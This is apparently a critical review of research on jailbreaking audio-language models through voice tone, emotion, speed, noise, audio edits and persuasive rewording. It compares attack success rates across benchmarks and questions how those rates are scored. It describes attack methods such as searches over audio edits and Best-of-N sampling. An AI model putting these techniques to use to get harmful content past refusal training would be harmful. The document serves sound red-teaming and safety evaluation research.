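On average, the wording, the voice and the choice of style each added 7 to 8 points. But on the two Qwen models, the voice added only 2 to 3 points, while the network's choice of style added about 13. The voice added 15 points on MERaLiON and 9 on Ultravox, and the network's choice added only 2 to 3 on each. The choice of emotion also determines how the request is rewritten, so the last column doesn't measure sound alone.

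In separate tests, Li and colleagues kept the original words and changed only the voice. Emotional delivery raised the attack success rate by 9.1 points on average. The rate was 13.3 points higher for elderly voices than for children's, and 8.3 points higher for men's voices than for women's. Li and colleagues suggest that models resist high-pitched voices better. Hughes and colleagues found no such pattern when they shifted the pitch of a single voice, so the differences may come from something else about the speakers.

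Li and colleagues also tested the styles learned from Qwen2-Audio on the October 2024 audio version of GPT-4o and an April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, combining them with plain requests and three existing jailbreaks. On GPT-4o the attack success rate rose by 2.1 to 9.5 points, or about one to five of the 50 test requests. The share of answers that the judge rated above 4 for harm rose by an average of 4.7 points on GPT-4o and 9.7 on Gemini. The paper doesn't separate the effects of voice and wording, so these results can't show that tone alone affects either model.

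### Six emotions at three intensities

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, kept the words and the speaker's voice the same across emotions. They used CosyVoice 2 to generate 8,320 recordings of the 520 AdvBench instructions, in a neutral voice and in five emotions (angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad), with each emotion at low, medium and high intensity. At least three people checked each recording against the text and labelled its emotion and intensity, and the team remade any recording on which they disagreed. These checks showed that listeners could follow the words, which few other experiments on edited speech have established.

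The researchers sent the recordings to ten models with a written instruction to respond to the speech. They set the models to always choose the most probable next word, which left little random variation between attempts. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer followed the request and contained harmful information. For each model, the table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer with neutral speech and with the emotion that drew the most harmful answers.

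| Model | Neutral | Highest-scoring emotion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5 | Sad | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | Sad | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.4 | Fearful | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| SALMONN-7B | 34.2 | Happy | 34.6 | 29.0 | 32.9 |
| SALMONN-13B | 72.9 | Disgusted | 88.1 | 72.3 | 82.7 |
| Typhoon-audio | 64.0 | Angry | 71.0 | 74.2 | 70.2 |
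| SpeechGPT | 17.5 | Sad | 15.6 | 17.7 | 15.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 3.3 | Angry | 3.5 | 3.7 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.7 | Disgusted | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1 | Disgusted | 3.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that medium intensity often poses the greatest risk, and that most models reach their highest rate of harmful answers at that level. Their figures support this only weakly. Medium intensity ranked highest on five of the ten models, by margins of 1 to 17 requests out of 520. If intensity had no effect, medium would rank highest on at least five of ten models about one time in five. The largest differences are also evidence against the conclusion. Medium was the least harmful intensity on both SALMONN models, and MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave harmful answers to 88 requests spoken in a very angry voice, compared with 19 at medium intensity and 17 in a neutral voice.

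The MiniCPM result is the best evidence in the study that emotion alone can weaken refusals, since the model usually refuses and the words didn't change. But Cheng and colleagues found that screaming lowered the same model's rate by 8 points. Emotion made much less difference to the five models with the lowest rates in neutral speech (the two Qwen models, DeSTA2.5-Audio and both Geminis). Averaged over the three intensities, no emotion raised their rates by more than 1.7 points. On SALMONN-7B and SpeechGPT, neutral speech drew more harmful responses than any emotion.

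### Explicit requests in an authoritative tone

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how a persuasive voice strengthens a jailbreak that wraps the request in a story. As a control, Yu and colleagues removed the story and asked for harmful content directly, using typed requests, plain synthetic speech and an authoritative voice with a low pitch, a steady pace and firm intonation. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 5% of the typed requests and 6% of each kind of spoken request. Yu and colleagues report that every model they evaluated stayed below 10%, though the table for this control has figures only for GPT-4o. They conclude that tone alone is not enough to overcome the models' refusals.

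Elsewhere in the same paper, Yu and colleagues reach a different conclusion from similar evidence. They read explicit requests from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests, in a neutral voice and in an urgent one. The urgent voice raised the attack success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o's real-time version and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They describe this as an increase of up to 30% and say that delivery alone can work as an attack. But they list 300 requests for this collection, so the increases come to about two and four requests, and chance could easily produce either.

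The voice made more difference when the requests kept their story framing. Averaged over three collections of requests, GPT-4o's real-time version gave harmful answers to 48% of the stories in a neutral voice and 54% to 57% in the five persuasive styles. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for 87% in the neutral voice and 85% to 89% in the persuasive styles, so some styles worked slightly worse than neutral.

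The paper's figures for Qwen2.5-Omni are harder to use because it gives the neutral-voice jailbreak success rate on AdvBench as 56% in one table and 80% in another, so the best style added either 28 points or 4. The table with the higher figure also labels its styled results as the authoritative voice, although they match the results for the best of the five styles on each model. Only 13% of the failed spoken attempts on Qwen2.5-Omni were safety refusals. In the other 87%, the model stopped early or got stuck repeating sentences.

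### Why the results differ

The story results and the control may both be correct. A rise from 48% to 57% multiplies the odds of a harmful answer (the ratio of harmful answers to all others) by about 1.4. If a tone always had this effect on the odds, it would raise a rate of 1% to 1.4% and a rate of 6% to about 8%. The rise from 1% to 1.4% is close to what the urgent voice did to GPT-4o. The rise from 6% to 8% would be hard to tell from chance even with all 520 AdvBench requests, so a result of 6% in both voices doesn't rule it out. If this explanation is right, tone has a small effect that matters only when the wording has already made a harmful answer about as likely as a refusal. Yu and colleagues' own comparisons fit this explanation for GPT-4o but give it little support for Gemini, where the styles didn't consistently help.

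Wording explains part of the gap between StyleBreak and the emotion study. Both used AdvBench and CosyVoice 2, and both tested Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. The emotion study kept the words the same, and Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to at most 0.4% of requests in any emotion. StyleBreak reached 22.2% on the same model. According to StyleBreak's own breakdown, the expressive voice contributed only 2.6 points of that, the emotional rewriting 7.0, and the network's choice of style 12.6.

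Choosing a different style for each request can also succeed where one fixed style fails. Li and colleagues found that the most effective style on Qwen2-Audio varied from request to request, so the average effect of any single style understates what an attacker can gain by picking one for each request. A 2026 survey by Feng and colleagues, largely the same team as the emotion study, found that a random search over ways of speaking was the strongest of the attacks they ran on ten open models. An experiment with one authoritative voice, like Yu and colleagues' control, can't detect this weakness.

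The choice of judge matters as much as any of these. In StyleBreak, adding the expressive voice raised the four-model average by 7 points according to the text classifier. It raised the share of answers without a refusal phrase by 14 points, the share with a high harm rating by 13, and the share that broke a safety policy by only 2. Li and colleagues note that Ultravox often agreed to help and then gave little harmful content, which some of these measures would count as a successful jailbreak. In the emotion study, SALMONN-7B gave an answer without a refusal phrase to 20% of typed requests and 87% of spoken ones, but GPT-4o judged only 24% and 28% of the answers harmful.

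Differences between models and voices also contribute to the disagreement. When Li and colleagues replaced the speech synthesiser CosyVoice 2 with VoxInstruct, Qwen2-Audio's rate for plain requests fell from 10% to 0%. An apparent effect of emotion could come partly from the synthesiser, especially if a study produces its emotional and plain speech in different ways. This is less of a problem for the emotion study because it used one synthesiser and people checked every recording.

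### Panic, speed and whispering tested separately

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, designed their experiment to avoid most of these problems. They used Microsoft's Azure synthesiser to read 100 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench in six styles, keeping the words the same. Five styles used one female voice. The commanding style used a male voice because the female voice could not go low enough, so any effect of that style could come from the tone or the change of speaker. Qian and Li equalised the loudness and removed five requests, three of them because a speech recogniser got at least 5% of the words wrong. They counted an answer as a successful jailbreak only if it contained more than 50 tokens of substantive harmful content and at least two of three automatic judges voted that it succeeded.

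The results for Qwen2-Audio, with one attempt per request, are far larger than in the emotion study.

| Delivery | Harmful answers out of 95 | Attack success rate (%) | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 4.2 | 150 |
| Panic | 38 | 40.0 | 185 |
| Anger | 35 | 36.8 | 175 |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7 | 235 |
| Commanding (male voice) | 29 | 30.5 | 140 |
| Whisper | 28 | 29.5 | 120 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with earlier work on the same model. In the emotion study, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 1.2% of angry requests, a slightly lower rate than for neutral ones. Qian and Li's fast delivery, about 1.6 times the neutral speed, raised the rate by 29 points, but Cheng and colleagues saw a rise of about one point when they sped recordings up 1.5 times. A lenient judge probably doesn't explain the gap, because Qian and Li's standard was fairly strict and their judges agreed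 well with people on 200 answers. The synthesiser or the choice of requests might explain part of it. Feng and colleagues have published their recordings, but Qian and Li withheld their data and code to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't easily find the cause.

The results also suggest that the style of delivery mattered less than the request. Together, the six deliveries got harmful answers to 44 of the 95 requests, only six more than panic alone. If each delivery had succeeded independently, the total would have been about 84. Instead, those 44 requests succeeded with nearly four of the six deliveries on average. Almost any unusual delivery seems to have worked on the same group of requests, so an attacker would gain little by choosing carefully among deliveries. StyleBreak's network gained more on this model, but it could also choose different wording.

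The voice mattered more than the wording in this experiment. Adding emotional phrases and reading them in a flat voice succeeded on 11 of 95 requests, compared with 4 for the plain wording. Reading the plain wording with emotion succeeded on 44, but that equals the total for all six deliveries, so the comparison appears to set six attempts against one. A panicked delivery alone still succeeded on 38 with one attempt per request, far more than the emotional wording.

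Qian and Li also ran the attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and SALMONN. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%) in at least one of the six deliveries, compared with 2.1% for a single neutral recording. Six independent attempts at 2.1% would succeed on about 12% of requests, so repetition could produce much of the rise. The paper gives no results for single deliveries on GPT-4o, so its figures don't contradict Yu and colleagues, who tested one delivery at a time on that model and found almost no effect.

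It is also unclear whether real human speech has the same effect. Qian and Li had three people read 20 requests each in a panicked voice, and 25 of the 60 recordings got a harmful answer. They report no neutral recordings by the same speakers, so it is unclear how much the panic added. Yu and colleagues compared plain and authoritative human speech, but only on 20 requests wrapped in a story. The authoritative voice succeeded on two more requests than the plain voice on both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

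The evidence suggests that the tone of a blunt request, when fixed throughout, has an effect of at most a few points on GPT-4o and Gemini. Studies disagree about the effect on Qwen2-Audio, and very angry speech seems to have a large effect on MiniCPM-o-2.6.

### Newer models

All four models in Qian and Li's experiment date from 2024 or earlier, although the paper appeared in 2026. Tests of newer models measure related behaviour, such as refusals of harmless requests or responses to a distressed speaker, but don't compare a harmful request in a whispered or urgent voice with the same request spoken plainly. None of the tone studies varies emphasis on its own.

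*AOR-Bench* (2026) measures how often models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and repeats the requests with different emotions, speeds and speaker genders. Gemini 2.5 refused 65.8% of them in a neutral voice, 67.3% in a fearful one and 68.5% in a happy one. Qwen3-Omni refused less often when the voice was emotional, going from 49.8% in a neutral voice to 45.5% in a fearful one and 44.5% in a happy one. Faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more often and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni less often. Delivery can therefore still shift a newer model's refusals by a few percentage points, and the direction can differ between models. The results don't show whether refusals of harmful requests would shift by the same amount.

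In other tests, newer models pay too little attention to how someone speaks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*VoxSafeBench*, 2026) found that leading models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. They also wrote requests that were harmless as text but called for a different answer because of the speaker, such as an agitated person asking how to use a newly sharpened knife. The best models usually recognised such cues when asked about them directly, and they responded sensibly when the cue was written down. When they could only hear the cue, they often answered as usual, even though Wang and colleagues had reminded them that the speaker's voice might matter. In the *ParaBridge* (2026) case studies, Qwen3-Omni also largely ignored a child's voice or a speaker's emotion when it had no special instructions.

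## AJailBench, and whether the model still heard the request

Li and colleagues' search rewarded any answer other than a refusal. Such a search can end up choosing sounds that garble the words, because a model that mishears a harmful question may not refuse it. The risk is greater with signal edits, which can make speech unintelligible. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who introduced AJailBench in *Audio Jailbreak*, tried to avoid the problem by searching only among edits that keep the meaning of the request. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026) presented an expanded version at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

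### The prompts and the seven edits

AJailBench has 1,495 spoken prompts in 10 categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation. They are text jailbreaks read aloud, unlike the direct requests in AdvBench. Song and colleagues took some from research papers and Reddit posts, generated others automatically, and kept only those that got past ChatGPT's safety filters. Google's speech synthesiser read them in 118 voices with British, American, Australian and Indian accents. Some of the generated prompts contain garbled words, which the synthesiser spelled out.

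The wording alone therefore gets models to answer many of the requests, and the benchmark measures how much the audio edits add to that effect. Time-domain edits change the volume, cut out up to a tenth of a second, or fade the recording in and out. Frequency-domain edits shift the pitch, or change the speed without changing the pitch. Mixing edits add background sound (rain, crying, a horn or music) or a steady tone too low or too high for people to hear.

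The high tone, above 20,000 hertz, can't reach most open models as intended. Whisper takes audio at 16,000 samples per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz. Converting the audio to that rate removes the tone or, if the high frequencies aren't filtered out first, turns it into a lower tone that people can hear.

### How the search works

Nobody can calculate in advance which edit will get the model to answer, so an attacker has to try them, and each try uses one query. Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier tries to choose the next one. Song and colleagues describe each edit with two numbers between 0 and 1, so every possible edit is a point in a square. One number selects a combination of edit types, such as trimming plus noise plus a pitch shift, and the other sets their strength.

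To score a point, the software edits the recording, sends it to the model and compares the answer with a list of standard refusals:

$$S(r) = \max_{q \in R}\ \cos\big(\mathrm{emb}(r), \mathrm{emb}(q)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the answer, $R$ is the list of refusals, and $\mathrm{emb}$ turns a sentence into a vector that reflects its meaning. The cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a low score means the answer resembles none of the refusals. The search minimizes this score.

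The software starts with 10 points spread over the square. It then splits the results into the best 10% and the rest, and estimates each group's density across the square. It draws 24 candidates from the region where the best results lie, tries the one with the highest ratio of "best" density to "rest" density, and repeats. The best group has only one member after 10 tries and five after 50, so the search begins by looking near a single result that may have been lucky.

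This method works well when nearby points give similar results. That is plausible for the strength of an edit, but less so for the number that selects the combination, unless neighbouring values stand for similar combinations. Song and colleagues don't say how they ordered the combinations or how many tries the search made.

Song and colleagues also didn't test the same number of random edits, so their results can't show whether the search beat chance. Hughes and colleagues' earlier evolutionary search hadn't improved over time. Each of the seven edit types made up roughly 12% to 16% of the choices in Song and colleagues' search, compared with about 14% under random choice, which gives little sign of a strong preference. They nevertheless conclude that speed changes and fades, the two most common, weaken the models most.

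### How the meaning score works

Song and colleagues allowed only edits that kept the recording similar enough in meaning to the original. They transcribed the recordings with Whisper and compared the texts with GPTScore, a metric that uses a language model to rate text, but they don't give the exact formula. They increased the strength of each type of edit step by step until the similarity dropped below a minimum, and kept the search within that limit.

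To help set the minimum similarity, three undergraduates rated 150 recordings from 0 (inaudible) to 10 (completely clear). The recordings had been through 1 to 15 successive rounds of random edits, with 10 recordings for each number of rounds. After 13 rounds, most scored below 4, and a score of 3 means that noise distorts most of the speech. Song and colleagues then applied 13 rounds of edits to the whole benchmark and set the minimum at 0.638, the average similarity between the transcripts before and after.

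This limit is generous. It equals the average similarity at the stage where listeners struggled with most recordings, so a recording that barely passes may be very hard to follow. As safeguards, Song and colleagues also stopped the search at 10 rounds instead of 13 and checked every edited recording by hand for intelligibility. The manual checks matter more than the score, but the paper doesn't report how many recordings failed or how strict the checkers were.

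### Results with and without the search

Song and colleagues tested seven models on the unedited prompts and five of them on the edited ones. They define the attack success rate as the share of answers that contain no refusal phrase, such as "Sorry, I can't". Separately, GPT-4o judged whether each answer broke a safety policy and rated its relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5. Each cell below gives the result for unedited prompts, then for prompts with edits found by search.

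| Model | No refusal phrase (%) | Breaks policy (%) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6 → 43.3 | 57.7 → 47.1 | 1.8 → 1.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1 → 52.6 | 66.4 → 53.7 | 3.1 → 2.7 |
| DiVA | 58.0 → 67.4 | 58.0 → 50.3 | 2.7 → 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1 → 73.7 | 77.3 → 75.3 | 3.3 → 2.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.5 → 31.4 | 35.0 → 24.9 | 2.8 → 2.6 |

(Song and colleagues call the last model GPT-4o, but their list of settings names an audio preview of the smaller GPT-4o mini.)

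The edits raised the share of answers without a refusal phrase on all five models, by 8 points on average. In the same set of answers, the share that broke a policy fell on all five, by 9 points on average, and relevance also fell. Song and colleagues conclude that the edits make the models less safe, but the table fits at least as well with the models mishearing more of the prompts and giving more answers that were neither refusals nor harmful.

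The harm ratings, also on a scale of 1 to 5, give the original conclusion some support. They rose on four of the five models, but only Gemini's rise (0.35) was larger than the variation between repeated runs (about 0.22).

The paper also reports different attack success rates for the same unedited prompts in two tables, without explaining why. SALMONN's rate is 35.6% in one table and 13.7% in the other, and DiVA's is 58.0% in the first and 75.2% in the second. The gap for SALMONN is larger than any effect of the search. The 2026 version describes its results as averages of five runs, but they match the 2025 version's results to the third decimal place, and the 2025 version doesn't mention repeated runs.

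SALMONN's results also show how unreliable a list of refusal phrases can be. GPT-4o judged that 57.7% of its answers to unedited prompts broke a policy, but only 35.6% lacked a refusal phrase, so at least 22% of the answers contained a refusal phrase and were still judged violations. Either the phrases turn up in answers that don't refuse, or the judge flagged some refusals. Song and colleagues describe SALMONN as extremely strict, but its relevance score of 1.8 fits better with Yang and colleagues' finding that it often went off topic.

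People also rated some of the answers. They found slightly fewer violations than GPT-4o did but ranked the models in the same order. They rated only answers to unedited prompts, though GPT-4o's ratings most need checking on edited prompts, where answers are more likely to go off topic.

### Four outcomes

Leaving aside requests to repeat the question, an edited request can end in four ways:

- The model hears the request and refuses.
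- The model hears the request and gives a harmful answer.
- The model mishears the request and gives a harmless answer.
- The model mishears the request and gives a harmful answer, for example because it caught one alarming word and talked about that.

A result shows that the edit got past the model's refusal training only if the model heard the request and gave a harmful answer. The scoring methods differ in how they treat the other cases. In the table, "success" means that the method counts the case as a successful attack.

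| Outcome | List of refusal phrases | Harm classifier | Judge that compares answer and request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard, refused | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Heard, harmful answer | Success | Success | Success |
| Misheard, harmless answer | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Misheard, harmful answer | Success | Success | Usually failure |

Matching responses against a list of refusal phrases can also produce the opposite error, since it would count "Sorry, I can't make out the recording" as a refusal.

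The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, first unedited and then with each of two edits. Edit A makes it mishear 30 requests and doesn't change how often it refuses the rest. Edit B makes it mishear 50 and doubles the chance that it answers a request it hears correctly.

| Invented example | Unedited | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard, refused | 90 | 63 | 40 |
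| Heard, harmful answer | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Misheard, harmless answer | 0 | 28 | 50 |
| Misheard, harmful answer | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Success by refusal phrases | 10% | 37% | 60% |
| Success by harm classifier | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Harmful answers among requests heard | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Judged by refusal phrases, edit A looks like a powerful attack, although it only garbled the words. A harm classifier makes edit B look useless, although it weakened the model's refusals. The bottom row gives the right answer in both cases, but calculating it requires knowing which requests the model heard. Those may be the short or simple requests, so the fair comparison is with the same requests unedited.

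Misrecognition may also hide some of the effect of speech in AJailBench. Qwen2-Audio, Gemini and GPT-4o mini refused the prompts more often when spoken than when typed. For example, GPT-4o mini answered 19.0% of spoken prompts and 31.7% of typed ones without a refusal phrase. Song and colleagues infer that adding speech does not weaken safety training. But many of these prompts work because of their elaborate wording, and a model that misses part of a long spoken prompt may also miss part of the jailbreak.

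Experiments can separate these outcomes by adding a category. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models on harmful requests that mix two languages in one sentence, which changes the wording rather than the sound. GPT-4.1 sorted each answer into refusal, jailbreak or "deflection", an off-topic answer that doesn't refuse. Refusals fell from 81.5% for single-language requests to 69.8% for requests that mixed two languages other than English. Harmful answers rose by 4.5 points and deflections by 7.3. Checking the answers against a list of refusal phrases would probably have counted most of the combined 11.8 points as jailbreaks, more than twice the real increase in harmful answers.

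Deflections are hard to tell from jailbreaks in practice. Two people labelled 180 of the answers and disagreed on 24, 21 of them over whether the answer was a deflection or a jailbreak. They never disagreed about whether an answer was a refusal or a jailbreak. Ceccatelli and colleagues also made harmless versions of the requests that mixed languages in the same way. If a model answers those sensibly, it can probably follow the harmful ones too. None of the main studies of accent, speed or noise ran this control by applying the same edits to harmful and harmless requests.

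### Checks on the words

Most researchers check intelligibility with a speech recogniser, and the usual measure is the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{added words}}{\text{words in the true text}}$$

In their 2026 comparison of attacks, Feng and colleagues transcribed the recordings with the large version of Whisper and set a maximum error rate for each language. The limit was 25% of words for English, German, French and Spanish, and 30% for Russian, Portuguese and Italian. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, they counted characters instead of words and set limits of 15% to 20%. They made a new recording whenever one exceeded its limit.

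They first tried this on 40 recordings per language with varied accents, emotions, ages and speaking rates. Of the 400 recordings, 389 passed. All 40 passed in Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, 39 each in English, German and Russian, 38 each in Chinese and Portuguese, and 36 in Italian. The average error rate was below 6% in every language except Italian, where it was 29%. Since 36 of the Italian recordings passed, a few very bad transcripts probably raised the average, as with Roh and colleagues' Kenyan voice.

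A separate trial covered signal edits in English, with eight random combinations of edits for each of 20 requests. The average word error rate was 1.9%, and 95% of the recordings were at or below 10%. Feng and colleagues don't break down the error rate by type of edit, so the trial doesn't show whether noise or speed caused more errors.

The harmful requests average about 14 words, so under the 25% limit a recording could pass with three words wrong. The measure also counts every word equally. Suppose the question is "How do I get wine out of a wool coat?" If a recogniser transcribes "wine" as "twine", it makes one error in ten words, and the recording passes even though the question has changed. If it writes "How I get wine out of the wool coats", it makes three errors, and the recording fails although the meaning is clear. Qian and Li's 5% limit would reject both.

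A meaning score like the one in AJailBench is meant to solve this problem by comparing sentences rather than single words. But someone has to decide how much similarity is enough, and 0.638 has no obvious interpretation.

The emotion study, AJailBench and SpeechJBB all used human listeners to check whether a person could still make out the request. Listeners who have already read a request can follow a much noisier recording of it than listeners who haven't, so it matters whether the checkers knew the text. People may also follow speech that a model can't, or the reverse.

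The 50-word minimum that Cheng and colleagues used removes short, confused replies, but a model can easily write 200 words answering the wrong question. Manual review, as in Hughes and colleagues' study, catches these cases if the reviewer compares each answer with the request. It takes a lot of time, and reviewers usually look only at apparent successes. It can therefore correct an inflated success rate, but it can't find requests that failed because an edit made the model mishear them.

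### Why a separate transcript is not enough

A Whisper transcript shows how Whisper recognised the speech, and the result depends on which recogniser is used. On the same spoken conversations, *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the small version of Whisper made up to nearly three times as many errors as the large one.

A low word error rate from Whisper makes it more likely that the tested model heard the request, but doesn't prove it, because the two are different systems. Even if the tested model uses Whisper's encoder, its developers may have trained the encoder further, and a coarse adapter like SALMONN's may lose a word that Whisper's own decoder would have recovered. Whisper can also make errors that the tested model doesn't, for example when its decoder invents text for a noisy passage.

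A researcher could instead ask the tested model for its own transcript. Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, did this with Qwen2-Audio and other models, using ordinary speech rather than harmful requests. They also asked Qwen2-Audio whether its transcript would be reliable. In most cases it answered yes, even for recordings it then transcribed with many errors. Showing it one good and one bad example first helped only a little. A researcher therefore has to compare the transcript with the true text instead of relying on the model's own assessment.

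The model's internal vectors are more informative. Javadi and colleagues trained a small classifier on the output of Qwen2-Audio's encoder to predict how badly the model would transcribe each recording, in four grades from no errors to more than 30%. The classifier scored 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the grades, compared with 71 for the best existing method. It works before the model writes anything, so a voice assistant could use it to decide when to ask the speaker to repeat the question. In a jailbreak test, it could separate the requests a model had probably misheard from the rest, though it was trained on noise, music and reverberation, not on changes of speed or pitch.

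A transcript from the tested model is still limited evidence that it heard the request. Transcribing and answering are different tasks, so a model may transcribe a request correctly and still miss its point when answering. A model with strong refusals may also decline to transcribe harmful words, which would look like a failure to hear them.

### How strong an edit can be before the words are lost

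The noise level at which a model stops understanding speech varies from recording to recording. For each recording, Javadi and colleagues changed only the relative loudness of the speech and the noise, and looked for the lowest signal-to-noise ratio at which Qwen2-Audio got no more than 10% of the words wrong. These limits varied widely for background noise, for music, and for noise combined with reverberation. Two recordings with the same signal-to-noise ratio can give very different transcripts, depending on the speaker, the words and the kind of noise. The exact signal-to-noise ratio predicted a transcript's grade poorly, scoring 58 compared with the classifier's 81.

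*AnchorPrompt* (2026) treats white noise at −20 decibels as loud enough that a model should normally decline to answer questions about the audio. This threshold is a design choice, and some questions may still be answerable at that level. The loudest noise in Hughes and colleagues' single-edit tests went beyond it.

Song and colleagues found that the similarity of Whisper's transcripts dropped sharply when they slowed recordings below 0.6 times normal speed or sped them up beyond 1.2 times. Feng and colleagues sped recordings up to 1.25 times with few errors, so the upper limit probably depends on the recordings. Song and colleagues' prompts are long and sometimes contain garbled or spelled-out words, which are harder to follow at any speed. Hughes and colleagues found that attack success was near zero above three times normal speed. In AJailBench, small pitch shifts did not harm the transcripts,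 but larger ones quickly lowered their similarity.

Cheng and colleagues' speed edit, 1.5 times normal, lies in between. They published no transcripts from the models they tested, so lost words may explain some of the falls they found at that speed. Mishearing is less likely to explain the results of Feng and colleagues' signal edits, which got more harmful answers than unedited speech even though Whisper transcribed nearly every word correctly.

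## Ten open models under one protocol, and what is known of commercial voice models

Feng and colleagues got those results while comparing five attacks on ten open models. They wanted a common test because success rates from separate studies are hard to compare. Qwen2-Audio's rate on plain speech, for example, runs from 1.9% in Roh and colleagues' test to 16.8% in Cheng and colleagues'. The two tests used different requests, synthesisers and scoring rules. The number of attempts also varies between studies.

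Another team had already built a common test, with a different set of models, different requests and a different judge. Readers can compare attacks within each study, but not rates across the two.

### JALMBench

In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took 246 requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and two similar collections, leaving out near-duplicates and harmless entries, and had Google's synthesiser read them in a neutral American voice. The models always chose the most probable next word. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. Human graders disagreed with it on three of 180 answers.

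Two of the eight attacks change only the sound. The first applies 18 fixed edits from Cheng and colleagues' toolkit, one at a time. Peng and colleagues don't explain how they combined the 18 results, but they almost certainly counted a jailbreak as successful if any edit worked. This attack raised Qwen2-Audio's jailbreak rate nearly fivefold, whereas most single edits had lowered it in Cheng and colleagues' tests. The second attack is Best-of-N, with 600 random versions of each request.

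The table compares these with an attack that changes the wording, in which GPT-4 rewrote each request in 40 persuasive ways and the synthesiser read the rewrites aloud. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Plain speech | Any of 18 fixed edits | Best-of-N, 600 versions | Any of 40 persuasive rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 20.7 | 69.5 | 81.3 | 93.1 |
| Spirit LM | 27.2 | 91.1 | 91.5 | 89.8 |
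| GLM-4-Voice | 19.5 | 61.0 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.6 | 92.3 | 98.8 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3 | 34.1 | 85.4 | 93.5 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 94.7 |
| DiVA | 7.7 | 11.8 | 85.3 | 87.4 |
| Freeze-Omni | 13.0 | 32.1 | 89.8 | 95.9 |
| VITA-1.0 | 41.5 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 91.1 |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.6 | 58.1 | 90.2 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3 | 5.7 | 65.4 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7 | 9.3 | 97.6 | 83.7 |
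| Average | 21.5 | 54.2 | 88.9 | 90.4 |

(The paper also gives GLM-4-Voice's rate on plain speech as 26.4%, which would make the average 22.1%. Its summary of defences attaches several averages to the wrong attacks, so the figures here come from the results for each model.)

The fixed edits had little effect on the two commercial models. With them, six more of the 246 requests succeeded on GPT-4o-Audio and nine more on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On most of the open models, the edits at least doubled the jailbreak rate. Studies using the same toolkit got different results. When Cheng and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of 32 combined edits worked, Qwen2-Audio had a higher jailbreak rate than SpeechGPT (48.8% against 42.4%). In JALMBench, SpeechGPT's rate is twice Qwen2-Audio's.

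In JALMBench, Best-of-N succeeded on 65% of the requests to GPT-4o-Audio in 600 attempts, close to the 71% that Hughes and colleagues reached in 7,200. JALMBench's rates may be somewhat inflated, because with 600 attempts the judge is more likely to mistake at least one failure for a success. Hughes and colleagues read every apparent success, whereas Peng and colleagues checked only a small sample for JALMBench.

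On average, 40 persuasive rewordings did about as well as 600 random edits with Best-of-N. A successful attack took about 13 attempts with rewording, compared with 58 for Best-of-N. The persuasive requests already succeeded 86.3% of the time when typed, so speaking them added little.

The two wording attacks that used one fixed template did much worse. In speech, the one that wraps the request in nested stories succeeded 21.8% of the time, and the one that uses a role-play prompt succeeded 22.8% of the time, hardly different from plain speech. Much of the difference between strong and weak attacks in JALMBench therefore comes from the number of versions tried.

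AdvWave has the highest average, 96.2%, but this figure reflects changes in wording. In the version Peng and colleagues used here, GPT-4o rewrote the text in up to 30 rounds, guided by the tested model's previous answers, and a synthesiser read out each new text. They class AdvWave as an audio attack and cite it as evidence that models are vulnerable to manipulated sound.

### Accents, human voices and languages in JALMBench

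Peng and colleagues also tested the plain requests in different accents. The attack success rate, averaged over the 12 models, was 22.1% for both American and British voices, 23.8% for Australian and 24.5% for Indian ones. They say in the introduction that accents other than American tend to raise the rate, but conclude in the analysis that accent has little effect, which fits these figures better. Accent did have a large effect on two open models. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27% to about 40% with each of the three non-American accents, and SALMONN's fell from 39% to 19% with the British voice.

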